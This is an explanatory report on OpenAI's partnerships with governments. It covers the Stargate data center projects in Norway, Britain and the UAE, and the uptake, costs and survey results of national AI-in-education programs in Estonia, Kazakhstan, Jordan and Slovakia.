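OpenAI announced its first European data center project in July 2025, at Narvik in northern Norway, which has plenty of hydropower and a cool climate. Nscale, a London company that builds data centers and rents out the computers in them, would design and build the site. Nscale expected to own the site equally with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. Each would commit about $500 million to the first 20 megawatts, including $250 million in equity, according to Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive ‘Stargate’ datacentre in Norway*.

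The full plan was much bigger. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a capacity of 230 megawatts, an ambition to add 290 more, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia processors by the end of 2026. Norwegian start-ups and researchers would get priority access to some of the computers, and nearby businesses could use the waste heat.

OpenAI was to be an "initial offtaker". An offtaker is a customer that agrees to buy what a project produces, often before it is built. OpenAI would rent computing capacity, while Nscale and Aker paid for the construction and took the risk of delays and cost overruns. Such an agreement helps a builder raise money because lenders and investors are more willing to fund a data center that already has a large tenant. But OpenAI had written only that it "welcomes the opportunity" to be a customer, which expressed interest without committing it to pay.

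In November 2025, Norway's digitalization minister, Karianne Tung, laid the foundation stone for Stargate Norway, and *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative* (Eidum, 2025) named OpenAI and Microsoft as the two key clients. OpenAI was still presenting Stargate Norway as one of its projects in January 2026. In April, however, Microsoft agreed to rent capacity originally meant for OpenAI. OpenAI had held talks with Nscale but never reached an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

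Quartz (2026), citing a source who spoke to CNBC, reported that OpenAI had wanted about half of the site. OpenAI now plans to get computing power there through Microsoft, using money it has already committed under a $250 billion contract with Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI told ITPro (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*) that it was "moving ahead" with its plans in Norway. That claim is defensible because its models may still run in Narvik, but OpenAI would then be Microsoft's customer rather than Nscale's, and the project seems to have dropped the Stargate name.

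Construction continues, but on a later timetable. Nscale (2026) says the new agreement will bring more than 30,000 additional Nvidia processors to the site for Microsoft in 2027. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that in September the contractor Hent had contracts for three buildings, which it expected to finish in 2027. Their total capacity is 100 megawatts, less than half of the first 230 megawatts. The site will therefore almost certainly miss the original target of 100,000 processors by the end of 2026. Fenstad still described OpenAI as a customer, but if the April arrangement stands, it is one only indirectly, if at all.

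Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) reports that Norway's energy regulator warned Nscale of a fine for starting to build without submitting a required analysis of how others could use its waste heat. OpenAI had advertised that heat as a local benefit.

The larger risk is that the site now depends heavily on Microsoft, which has been pulling back from Nscale elsewhere. In October 2026, news emerged that Microsoft was withdrawing as the main customer of Nscale's first British data center, which a lack of power had badly delayed. In November, Microsoft turned down an option to more than double its contract with Nscale in Texas, according to *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026). Neither decision changes Microsoft's agreement in Narvik.

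### The pause in Britain

Stargate UK also relied on renting Nvidia processors from Nscale. On 9 April 2026, a week before the Norwegian news, OpenAI told ITPro that it was pausing the project because of energy prices and regulation. Google might rent the capacity instead. In both countries the data center could go ahead without OpenAI, because somebody else wanted the computers. A change of tenant may hardly matter to a government that mainly wants investment and construction jobs. It matters more to one that agreed to work with OpenAI in the hope of getting computing power for its researchers and public services, because the new tenant has made no such agreement.

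### The United Arab Emirates: a much larger project

Stargate UAE is a planned cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It is the first part of a campus planned to reach five gigawatts. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the whole campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

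The Emirati AI company G42 is building the cluster through its data center business, Khazna. According to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, Nvidia will supply the computers, Cisco will supply networking and security, and SoftBank is backing the project. OpenAI therefore has a bigger role than in Norway, where it was only going to rent. Reuters described OpenAI as the first customer in Abu Dhabi too.

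The first phase costs $30 billion, and it is unclear how the partners share that cost. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. In return, it got access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced American technology. G42 has close ties to the state, since Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls it, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

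The builders planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In December 2025, the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, promised that they would be ready in the third quarter and said more than 5,000 workers were already on the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). The builders seem to have missed that date. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the opening as expected during the year, and searches turn up no report that the computers are running. In October 2025, The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported that G42 expected to complete the full gigawatt in about three years.

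War has since changed the plans for the rest of the campus. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video presenting Stargate UAE as a potential target and showing its supposed location, near an air base that hosts American troops.

Officials are now likely to spread the remaining capacity across the country instead of putting it all on one site, according to The Straits Times. They are also considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The first phase should go ahead with some added protection. These details come from anonymous sources, who could not say how much the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI said it was making "good progress".

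OpenAI further expanded its relationship with the Emirates in November 2026, when it signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on matters including permits and investment. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, adds that funds from the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The Emirates could become OpenAI's host, customer and investor at once, a far deeper relationship than any other education member is known to have.

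### The health initiative

OpenAI has shown much less progress in health than in education. A week after the Davos launch, it promised European governments new health initiatives during 2026, but again it named no government that had signed, no hospital or service that would use its tools, and no result. Some education members were already using ChatGPT Edu in January. Health agreements may have followed since then.

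It is also hard to tell what OpenAI was proposing. Helping people understand health information could mean a chatbot that explains a hospital letter. Supporting the delivery of care could mean software that drafts a doctor's notes or suggests a diagnosis, where a mistake could do much more harm. A ministry would need different evidence for each use, and experience with ChatGPT in schools would provide little of it. The education program doesn't include a health service, so a government that wants one has to negotiate it separately.

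### Chile and the American SI Exports Program

A partnership with OpenAI can now involve very little infrastructure. Chile's non-binding memorandum, for example, covers civil-service training and help for start-ups, which could include technical advice and mentoring. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed it on 17 November 2026 at a conference in California. Constantin points out that Chile already had a national AI plan with 177 actions across 14 ministries, so the agreement adds a foreign partner to existing policy.

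The memorandum also has the backing of the American SI Exports Program, a US government scheme to help American companies sell AI abroad. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the scheme's term for AI. The scheme was still called the American AI Exports Program when the Commerce Department invited applications in April 2026. It aims to embed American technology deep in other countries' digital infrastructure, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026).

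It works in four steps:

1. American companies form a consortium, a group that applies together. One company acts as the "anchor member", which the official call in the Federal Register defines as the lead entity and the single point of contact.
2. The consortium proposes a package that covers every layer of an AI system: hardware, data, models, security and applications.
3. The Commerce Department reviews the package against national security, foreign policy and the program's own requirements.
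4. American officials offer the approved packages to foreign governments and companies from what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls a "menu".

The department received 78 applications and named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, the day before Chile signed. Nineteen companies, including OpenAI, anchor the 33 groups, and several lead more than one. Approved groups get faster reviews of their export applications, priority in talks between governments and priority referrals for federal financing, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Approval doesn't include a contract (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026), so the groups still have to find a buyer.

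On 30 November the department opened a second route for companies that already have a particular deal in mind. These applicants need to supply only the layers the deal requires. This route would suit agreements like Chile's, which involves no hardware, better than one that requires a full package, from chips to applications.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the exports program could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Chile's memorandum looks like such a case. Faster export reviews help a country import advanced chips, and federal financing helps it make expensive purchases, but Chile has not yet agreed to do either. American support may have added some diplomatic weight, and it could matter more if the talks lead to a purchase.

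### Does joining the education program lead to a data center?

Joining the program doesn't appear to commit a country to infrastructure. Seven of the eight first members had no data center agreement with OpenAI when the program began, and Slovakia bought its licenses as an ordinary one-year purchase. The exception, the United Arab Emirates, had announced its data center eight months before the program existed, so its membership can't have led to it.

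It is harder to tell whether joining the education program makes a later data center deal more likely. Only one of the six countries with data center plans was also in the program, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the comparison includes only countries with at least one kind of agreement and leaves out those with neither. Less than a year has also passed since the launch, which is a short time to negotiate a project worth billions of dollars.

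Joining the education program could plausibly lead to a data center, because the same part of OpenAI handles both and a government that has worked with the company on schools will know whom to call. But OpenAI seems to choose sites mainly for power, land and money. It went to Narvik for cheap hydropower and to Abu Dhabi for a partner that could take on a $30 billion project, and Osborne has courted Canada, which is not an education member, for its energy and land. An education ministry can't offer any of these, so a member country that lacks them is unlikely to get a data center just because its schools use ChatGPT.

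## How does Estonia's national program work, and what has its first year shown?

Estonia began bringing chatbots into its schools nearly a year before OpenAI launched Education for Countries. President Alar Karis announced the national program, AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), on 25 February 2025. Euronews reported that the government planned to start with 20,000 upper secondary students and 3,000 teachers that September. The name recalls Tiger Leap, the 1990s program that put computers and internet access into every Estonian school.

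Many Estonian students were already using AI before the government's program began. Piret Oppi, AI Leap's program manager, cites a study from early 2024 in which 90% of upper secondary students had used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47% of teachers in the same study said they had never used it at work. Oppi gives these figures in *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in Õpetajate Leht, Estonia's newspaper for teachers.

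Estonia's students already used AI a lot, and the worry was that they used it to get answers quickly and would think less for themselves. AI Leap therefore didn't set out to increase the use of AI, which was OpenAI's later aim with Education for Countries. "We won't use artificial intelligence the most, but we'll use it the smartest," Karis promised in AI Leap's *A New Chapter in e-Estonia's Development*.

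### Who runs AI Leap, and what does it cost?

A foundation set up in 2025 runs the program, with Ivo Visak as its chief executive. The president's digital council and the education ministry started it with technology entrepreneurs, including founders of Skype and the payments company Wise, according to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), a summary by the EU's network on education policy. The state and private donors each pay half the costs, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The main private partners are the telecommunications company Telia, Skaala Impact and the Smart Future Fund.

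School heads are responsible for the program in their own schools. Nine regional managers organize seminars and meetings between schools across seven regions, according to Euronews. Universities help develop the program and study its effects. The Estonian Language Institute tests how well AI models handle Estonian language and culture.

In 2025, AI Leap's *For whom and when* listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as companies in negotiations to supply the tools. It also described plans for summer tests of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, both of which teachers eventually received.

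Three different budget figures have appeared:

- €3.2 million for the program's first year, in *Estonia expands AI in schools with ChatGPT Edu rollout*.
- €6 million for 2026, in the same article, as the program takes in more schools.
- €4 million for the pilot year, in Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study on a website for public servants.

The first two figures are most likely for calendar years and the third for the 2025/26 school year, which overlaps with both. If so, adding them together would count some of the money twice. Alternatively, €3.2 million may have been an early estimate for the pilot year and €4 million a later one.

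The pilot cost €4 million, or about €160 for each of the roughly 25,000 students and teachers it covered. Slovakia paid about half that, €78.50, for each ChatGPT Edu license, but Estonia's budget also includes other expenses, such as teacher training.

The private half of the €4 million is harder to confirm. It should come to €2 million, but *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26* (Visak, 2026), a set of slides on the first year, puts private support at "over €1 million" from more than 30 supporters. Both figures can be true, though "over €1 million" would be an unusual way to describe €2 million.

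### How the AI Leap app answers a student

Teachers use standard premium chatbots, but students use a separate app, now called Iti. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built Iti on ChatGPT Edu. Its designers thought commercial chatbots were better suited to work than to learning because they produce a polished answer as fast as possible.

Apolitical gives the example of a student who asks for an essay about Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay, while the AI Leap app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The student therefore has to think about its purpose before getting any help.

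What should happen next depends on 19 criteria for the app's behavior, which Estonian educational psychologists developed. Here is how a conversation about the essay might continue if the app met five of them:

1. The student replies that the essay is history homework for next week. The app helps the student plan it, perhaps by asking which two gods would make a good comparison.
2. The student can't see how Ares and Athena differ, since both are gods of war. The app reassures the student that confusion is a normal part of learning.
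3. The student writes that Athena was Ares' mother. The app suggests checking how the two were related, so that the student can find the mistake.
4. The student argues that the Greeks admired Athena more. The app asks for the reasoning behind that.
5. Once the essay is finished, the app suggests trying the same kind of comparison on two Roman or Norse gods.

The developers continuously test the app against the criteria and adjust it where it falls short. This is a sensible way to keep a chatbot from going back to simply giving answers, but it tests only the app's behavior. An app could meet all 19 criteria without students learning more, for instance if they ignored its questions.

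The app keeps its replies short to avoid overloading students, and it answers only in Estonian except in language lessons. It can recognize warning signs in a conversation and direct the student to Estonian support services.

The AI Leap app resembles OpenAI's study mode, except that it acts as a tutor by default. But students can still open ordinary ChatGPT on their phones, so the app competes with a free product that does their homework for them. Before the launch, Visak pointed out in ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* that students already had a device in their pockets that answered everything.

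### Why students started months after their teachers

The foundation chose upper secondary schools for the pilot because their flexible curriculum made it easier to test the program and change it quickly, Visak told GovInsider. Teachers got their accounts in August 2025. Students were supposed to follow in September, but Estonia didn't yet have the rules it needed to protect minors' data, and parliament didn't change the law until December.

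While they waited, the developers tested the app with around 900 students between October and December. According to Apolitical, the students liked being asked questions instead of being given answers, and some raised concerns about AI's environmental impact. The app opened to all 10th and 11th grade students in late January 2026.

OpenAI said in January that it had reached more than 30,000 people in Estonia, which looks odd given this delay. At that point, AI Leap had given accounts to about 4,900 teachers and tested the app on about 900 students. Even the whole pilot covered only about 25,000 people. OpenAI's total must therefore include many people outside AI Leap, probably at universities, or people who had been promised access but didn't have it yet.

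### What teachers received

Every upper secondary teacher could get free premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. AI Leap trained teachers mostly through learning groups, in which teachers at the same school try out AI and compare what works in their subjects. Each school aims to have two group leaders, often teachers or IT specialists, who get advanced training and pass it on to their colleagues, according to Eesti Elu, an Estonian newspaper in Canada. AI Leap also commissioned teaching materials for subjects including math, history and music.

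The groups address a weakness in simply handing out accounts. A teacher can learn to write a prompt in an afternoon, but it takes longer to work out what homework should look like when every student can have a chatbot do it. Oppi's article argues that teachers should look at students' questions, decisions and corrections as well as their final answers, and that schools shouldn't leave each teacher to work this out alone.

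Nine in ten school heads had taken part in the foundation's training by the end of 2025, but only 67% of schools had successfully started AI learning groups by the end of the school year, according to Visak. Almost all schools (154 of 156) had joined the program by then, so about a third of them had the AI tools but no working learning group, the main support for using them.

### How many people use the tools?

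The program's measured uptake depends heavily on whether one counts people who were invited, opened an account or used the app recently. By March 2026, 7,700 of about 20,000 eligible students had activated the app, and just under half of those 7,700 used it each week. That is fewer than 3,850 weekly users, or less than a fifth of eligible students.

By May, many more students had opened accounts. Visak's slides give these figures for the ChatGPT tools:

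| May 2026 | Students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to open an account | 19,674 | 5,174 |
| Opened an account | 12,417 (63% of those invited) | 3,895 (75%) |
| Used it that month | 5,705 (29% of those invited) | 2,113 (41%) |

These numbers don't show whether regular use by students grew after March, because the March figure counts weekly users and the May figure counts monthly users, including anyone who opened the app only once that month.

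AI Leap missed its own targets for use. It aimed for 80% of invited people to open an account and 60% of account holders to use it each month, which would have made 48% of those invited monthly users. Teachers came fairly close, but students fell far short. AI Leap did meet its targets for signing up schools and sending invitations, which depended less on whether teachers and students wanted the tools.

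Low use of the app isn't necessarily a failure. Apolitical notes that the program doesn't try to increase use for its own sake, and a student who writes an essay without AI may be learning well. But many students who weren't using the app were probably using other AI tools. On a podcast of the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian think tank, Visak cited research showing that even before the program, around 90% of upper secondary students used AI models monthly and about 85% weekly. If that is still roughly true, most of the AI that Estonian students use lacks the safeguards and teaching methods that AI Leap built into its app.

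Public statements have tended to use the larger numbers. Education minister Kristina Kallas told Politico in May that about half of the country's 20,000 upper secondary students were using the platform, according to Fintech News Baltic. About half may well have opened an account by then, but far fewer used it in a given month. OpenAI's May figure of more than 20,000 students reached is close to the number of invitations, about 60% higher than the number of students who had opened an account, and more than three times the number who used one that month.

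The Estonian government had encouraged this way of counting from the start. In a school-year information pack, the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research (2025) listed the program's "impact" for 2025/26 as 100% of 10th and 11th grade students and 100% of upper secondary teachers. Those figures show who would get access, which a government can decide in advance, unlike the effect of that access.

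### A doubtful figure for teachers

Apolitical reports that 71% of teachers had activated their premium accounts by March 2026, up from 59% in December, and that the number using them each week rose from 1,456 to 3,523 over the same period.

The second claim is hard to believe. The program has about 4,900 teachers, and if 71% of them had active accounts, that is roughly 3,480 people, slightly fewer than the 3,523 supposed weekly users. The 3,523 is almost certainly the number of activated accounts, mislabeled. Apolitical wrote its case study with help from AI, which may have introduced the mistake.

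Only 2,113 teachers used ChatGPT in all of May, which supports the same conclusion. Apolitical's figures also include Gemini, which could explain some of the difference. But it is very unlikely that some 1,400 teachers used Gemini alone, because most teachers in AI Leap's spring survey used ChatGPT and only a third used Gemini. The best available figure for regular use by teachers is therefore the 41% who used their ChatGPT accounts in May.

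### What teachers reported after a year

AI Leap surveyed 1,117 teachers in November and December 2025 and 880 in April and May 2026. By spring, more than 90% were using AI for work, and they reported saving an average of 1.8 hours a week. Oppi gives the share as 95% of nearly 800 teachers. Its total may be lower than 880 because some teachers skipped the question.

That is a big change from the 47% who had never used AI at work in the earlier study. AI Leap probably contributed, since it gave teachers the tools and training. However, AI use was rising in many professions at the time, and Estonia has no comparison group of upper secondary schools outside the program. Only about 17% of the teachers AI Leap had invited to use ChatGPT answered the spring survey, and teachers who like AI may have been more willing to answer.

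The saving of 1.8 hours, about 5% of a 40-hour week, is useful, but it is the teachers' own estimate. People may remember the time AI saved them better than the time they spent correcting its work. The survey also doesn't show what teachers did with the extra time. Schools would benefit more if teachers spent it helping students than if they took on more paperwork.

Visak also compares how teachers changed their methods:

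| Because of AI, teachers had… | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed homework | 66% | 71% |
| Directed students to AI apps | 64% | 68% |
| Changed how they gave feedback | 43% | 48% |
| Changed how they assessed students | 29% | 31% |

So most teachers had already changed their homework by the first survey, before students got the app. The increases after that were small, and the two-point rise in assessment could easily be chance. Assessment is probably the hardest of the four for a single teacher to change, because it affects grades and depends on schoolwide rules. It may also be the most important, because a student graded only on the finished essay has a strong reason to choose a chatbot that writes essays over one that asks questions about them.

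### What students thought of the app

Students were much less enthusiastic. In a spring survey, 182 of them gave the app an average of 3.07 out of 5, below AI Leap's target of 4.2. They rated it slightly higher for helping them learn (3.21) and for giving easy-to-follow answers (3.32).

The app's net promoter score was −27.5, while AI Leap had hoped for a score above zero. Businesses use this score to measure whether customers would recommend a product. People normally rate how likely they are to recommend it from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 (promoters) minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6 (detractors), so it can range from −100 to 100. About 20% of the Estonian students were promoters, which means that about 47% were detractors.

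The students' main complaint was that the app asked too many questions. Others found ordinary ChatGPT better, or were confused when the app answered in Estonian while they were studying a foreign language. But some students liked the questions, and one compared the app to an assistant teacher because it didn't give the answer away.

These results may not be representative, because the 182 students who answered were only about 1.5% of those who had opened an account, and students with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. A low score also doesn't show that the app teaches badly, since students may prefer a tool that finishes their homework to one that makes them do it. But the app can't teach students who dislike it enough to avoid it, and the usage figures suggest that this is a problem.

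The early test with 900 students had been more encouraging, although the tool asked questions then too. Students may be more patient with a new tool in a trial than when they need it for homework due the next day. The developers also had less reason to publicize complaints before the launch than Visak had to report them afterward.

### What interviews add

Interviews at five upper secondary schools help explain why students used the app so little. A participant in AI Leap's student program, who was skeptical about AI at the start, interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers between February and April 2026 (Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru*, 2026). Use varied widely, mainly because of differences in how well schools had informed students about the app and how interested the students were. In some schools, people didn't know how to create an account or change a password.

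Students in these interviews said the app explained things well, but they found some of its guiding questions too simple and noticed that it made things up, as ordinary chatbots do. The app withheld answers, which made some students think and annoyed others.

Many students also viewed AI in general negatively. Some feared that using it would make them stupid, or make them look as if they couldn't cope on their own. Reluctance to use AI at all therefore explains at least part of the low use, and a better app might not change that reluctance. Teachers were more skeptical than students and used AI more when preparing lessons than when teaching them.

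In interviews for a student thesis, seven upper secondary math teachers said the app wasn't widely used because its step-by-step approach didn't always match what students expected or were used to. They said students mostly used AI to get solutions quickly. Seven teachers aren't a nationally representative sample, but their explanation was much the same as that of the students in the survey. Quick answers are also especially tempting in math, since a student can copy a worked solution line by line.

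AI Leap also held larger discussions between March and May, working with two national youth organizations to bring together 950 students at 18 schools. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026), students said most often that AI can't replace teachers and classmates. They also wanted clear agreements on when they may use it. A school could make such agreements without buying any software, and this might help more than another feature in the app, since students who don't know what their teacher allows have a good reason to hide their use of AI.

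The first year's figures cover access, use and opinion, but they don't measure learning. Visak (2025) set out broader aims at the start of the pilot, including better knowledge of school subjects, stronger study skills and fewer students dropping out. To measure learning, Estonia is relying on the trial by the universities of Tartu and Stanford, which includes more than 9,000 students, according to Visak.

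### The second year

AI Leap expanded in September 2026 before it had results on learning. The plan for 2026/27 adds 3,000 teachers and 38,000 students, about 10,000 of them new tenth-graders and 28,000 in vocational schools. Up to 15,000 teachers in basic schools (grades 1–9) can also get AI tools and training.

There is a reasonable case for not waiting. Students in these schools already use AI, so a delay wouldn't protect them from it, and tenth-graders would otherwise have had less support than the students a year ahead of them. But Estonia could spend a lot more money on an app that turns out not to help, and the expansion makes it harder to find students without access to compare with those who have it.

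Vocational schools seem keen to join. Visak said in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that he knew of none that didn't want to take part, and that some heads had been annoyed at having to wait. AI Leap had left vocational schools out of the first year partly out of caution and partly because their courses were changing. Their programs had recently moved to four years with many more general subjects, which involve more of the work students tend to use AI for.

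Teachers at the Pärnu vocational center had been using AI on their own, but unevenly. The center's director, Anneli Entson, hoped AI Leap would make this more consistent, and warned that teachers mustn't feel the program was being forced on them. In the program's first year, a third of schools didn't get their learning groups working. AI Leap is now starting with school heads. It planned to begin training them in September and to start monthly seminars for the groups' leaders in November, which seems a sensible response.

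Basic-school students don't have access to the app yet, and AI Leap is concentrating on their teachers. Some critics find this too hesitant because many younger students already use AI, and Visak acknowledges that they use it "massively". Still, the app's first year gives little reason to rush to give them access. Older students often avoided it, and younger ones would probably need closer supervision.

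The foundation is also changing the app. For 2026/27, Visak plans to make it more flexible and fit it to Estonian school curricula. The curriculum change should help almost everyone, since the app can ask better questions if they are based on what a class is studying. Flexibility is riskier. The app would be a better tutor if it could detect when a student needs a direct explanation rather than another question, as a student might after trying a problem twice. But if it becomes popular by giving answers more readily, it will lose much of what distinguishes it from the ordinary ChatGPT that students already have.

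## What have the other members done?

Estonia has published how many people opened accounts, how many used them each month and what its students disliked. The best-known figures for the other members come from OpenAI's May 2026 update, which listed four "concrete signals of positive impact" from Jordan, Greece, Kazakhstan and Slovakia. Most of these count users, prompts or training rather than measure what students learned. OpenAI described Estonia separately and gave no results for Italy's rectors, Trinidad and Tobago, or the United Arab Emirates, which were also among the first members.

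Members are also using the program in quite different ways. Kazakhstan, Slovakia and Armenia are distributing accounts, mostly for ChatGPT Edu, while Jordan and Singapore are getting OpenAI's help with their own tools, so their totals are hard to compare.

### Kazakhstan: 165,000 licenses and a private sponsor

Kazakhstan has the largest known rollout of ChatGPT Edu in the program. Its November 2025 memorandum promises at least 165,000 licenses a year for three years, all for educators and other staff, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education*. Of these, 100,000 go to teachers in preschools, schools and vocational colleges, and 62,800 go to university faculty and administrators, according to DKNews' *ChatGPT Edu to be introduced in Kazakhstan’s schools and universities*.

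Two ministries signed for Kazakhstan, one for AI and digital development and one for science and higher education, according to QazMonitor's *165,000 Educators in Kazakhstan to Gain Access to ChatGPT Edu* (2025). The separate ministry that runs schools did not sign, although about 60% of the licenses go to the part of the education system it runs.

The Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding, not taxpayers, pays for the licenses under its own agreement with OpenAI, and a local education technology company, Bilim Group, handles the integration, according to DKNews' *Kazakhstan rolls out AI in schools*. Bilim Group also has a commercial interest in schools, since it connects more than 15 digital education products, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Moves Early on AI in Education Through OpenAI Partnership*.

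The price does not seem to be public. Slovakia paid €78.50 for each license. At that rate, 165,000 licenses would cost about €13 million a year, or €39 million over the three years, but a buyer of that size would probably get a discount.

The number of licenses is not quite settled. El.kz, a Kazakh news site, reports that the education ministry has distributed its 100,000 and expects another 100,000 in the second half of the year. That would bring the total to 265,000, which is consistent with the memorandum's wording of "at least". El.kz also calls the project a pilot, while DKNews says it is a nationwide rollout, not a pilot. DKNews' description seems closer, since the licenses are promised for three years. If so, Kazakhstan committed to this scale before it had any results.

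By May, more than 84,000 educators across all 20 regions had completed AI training, according to OpenAI. In the first month, the 44,000 active educators sent ChatGPT an average of about 34 prompts each, or one or two per working day. Writing a single worksheet can take several prompts, so the average user may have done only a handful of tasks that month. The typical user probably did fewer, because a few heavy users usually pull up the average.

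The 44,000 make up about 27% of the 165,000 planned users, which is respectable for a first month. But people tend to try out a new tool when it arrives, so the figure can't show whether they kept using it. OpenAI also said that nine in ten educators surveyed found ChatGPT Edu useful for work. It did not say how many had answered, and a teacher who had used it only once could have agreed.

### Jordan: what does "engaged" mean?

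Jordan joined the program with its own product, Siraj, an Arabic-language assistant for public schools. The National Council for Future Technology, which works under the directives of Crown Prince Hussein, launched it. Council member Amer Abulaila built the pilot version in less than a month, according to a press release republished by Content Engine LLC (2025). Abulaila used Replit, a platform where people can create software by describing what they want in ordinary language.

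Siraj draws its answers from official school textbooks. This should keep them closer to the curriculum than a general chatbot's answers, and teachers can check them against a book the class already has. The answers can still be wrong, because a language model can get a textbook's content wrong. The Jordan Times' *Education Ministry unveils AI-powered educational assistant 'Siraj'* compares using Siraj to using a search engine. Teachers can also have Siraj prepare lessons, tests and worksheets.

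Replit explains how Abulaila could build the application so quickly, but not which language model writes the answers. OpenAI's formal role began after the pilot started. Jordan's digital economy ministry then signed a partnership with OpenAI to make Siraj more interactive and add services for teachers and school supervisors, according to Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site. The Government of Jordan's *OpenAI Includes Jordan in the “Education for Countries” Initiative* also describes OpenAI as supporting and developing an existing national project.

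Reported user counts differ widely between sources. Jordan News' *Siraj* gives a count for the end of 2025, and *266,000 students joined 'Siraj' learning platform*, from the state news agency Petra, gives one for 8 February 2026.

| Date | Who was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Students and teachers in the pilot | More than 100,000 | Content Engine LLC |
| End of 2025 | "Active users" | 202,262 | Jordan News |
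| February 2026 | Students with accounts | About 266,000 | Petra |
| May 2026 | Students who had "engaged" with Siraj | Over 1 million | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Teachers who had "engaged" with Siraj | Over 100,000 | OpenAI |

OpenAI did not define "engaged". If it means that students used Siraj themselves, the number of student users roughly quadrupled in a little over three months and reached more than 60% of the 1.6 million students in Jordan's public schools. That is possible, because in February the education ministry had just begun promoting Siraj in schools. The teacher figure is harder to explain, because Jordan's public schools have about 90,000 teachers, according to the press release, fewer than the number who reportedly engaged with Siraj. Private school teachers might make up the difference, or some people may have been counted twice.

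Another possibility is that OpenAI mixed up older numbers. Siraj had recorded 1,068,946 interactions by the end of 2025, and that figure could easily have been misreported as a number of students. Nothing proves that this happened, but the February figure is safer to use because it is a count of accounts, which are at least clearly defined.

Early use appears to have been light. In the same data, the 202,262 active users had averaged about five interactions each by the end of 2025, so many had probably tried Siraj only once or twice. Around 60,000 educators had taken part in training, equal to about two-thirds of the number of public school teachers.

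Jordan's ministry plans to evaluate Siraj's effect on learning outcomes and to have students and teachers check whether its answers are accurate and fit the curriculum, Jordan News reports. Without waiting for the results, OpenAI presented Siraj as a leading national model at the London forum in May, according to The Jordan Times' *AI learning assistant “Siraj” featured among leading global education models*.

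### Slovakia: five hours a week, and a choice of four tools

Slovakia's first licenses went to trainee teachers and their lecturers. By May, OpenAI had reported that more than 90% of university educators in an early survey felt more productive and that they were saving around five hours a week.

Five hours is about an eighth of a 40-hour week and nearly three times the 1.8 hours that Estonian teachers reported saving. OpenAI's update doesn't include the sample size, the wording of the questions or how people worked out the hours. The licenses were only four months old, so the people who answered had recently started using them. Lecturers may well save more time than school teachers, because they write more and spend less of the week in front of a class. But without details of the method, the five hours can't support a comparison with Estonia.

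In OpenAI's other Slovak example, a ministry team used Workspace Agents, an OpenAI tool for longer office tasks, to draft new professional standards for teachers and link them to the national framework of AI skills. OpenAI says this cut months of work to hours. This is plausible for a first draft, but much of the time spent on professional standards normally goes to consulting teachers and settling disagreements, which an agent can't do for a ministry.

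The extension to about 80,000 school teachers has been slower. Education minister Tomáš Drucker announced on 12 May that they would be offered ChatGPT licenses. Teachers could refuse, and the state would pay only for the licenses they used, according to TASR. This is better for taxpayers than buying a fixed number in advance, because the state pays less if few teachers use ChatGPT.

By autumn the offer had changed from one company's product to four. On 3 October the ministry reminded school heads to activate the account they needed for the AI tools, according to Teraz.sk's *Rezort školstva pripomína riaditeľom aktiváciu účtu pre AI nástroje* (2026). Later that month schools could order the tools for teachers and specialist staff through an application called DigiEdu, Noviny.sk reported.

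Schools had ordered almost 150,000 licenses by 30 October, according to Teraz.sk's *Školy si objednali už takmer 150.000 AI licencií* (2026). That is nearly two for each of the 80,000 teachers, so many of them must have asked for more than one tool. This is sensible because the tools are free and nobody yet knows which works best in Slovak classrooms, but it means that orders will overstate use.

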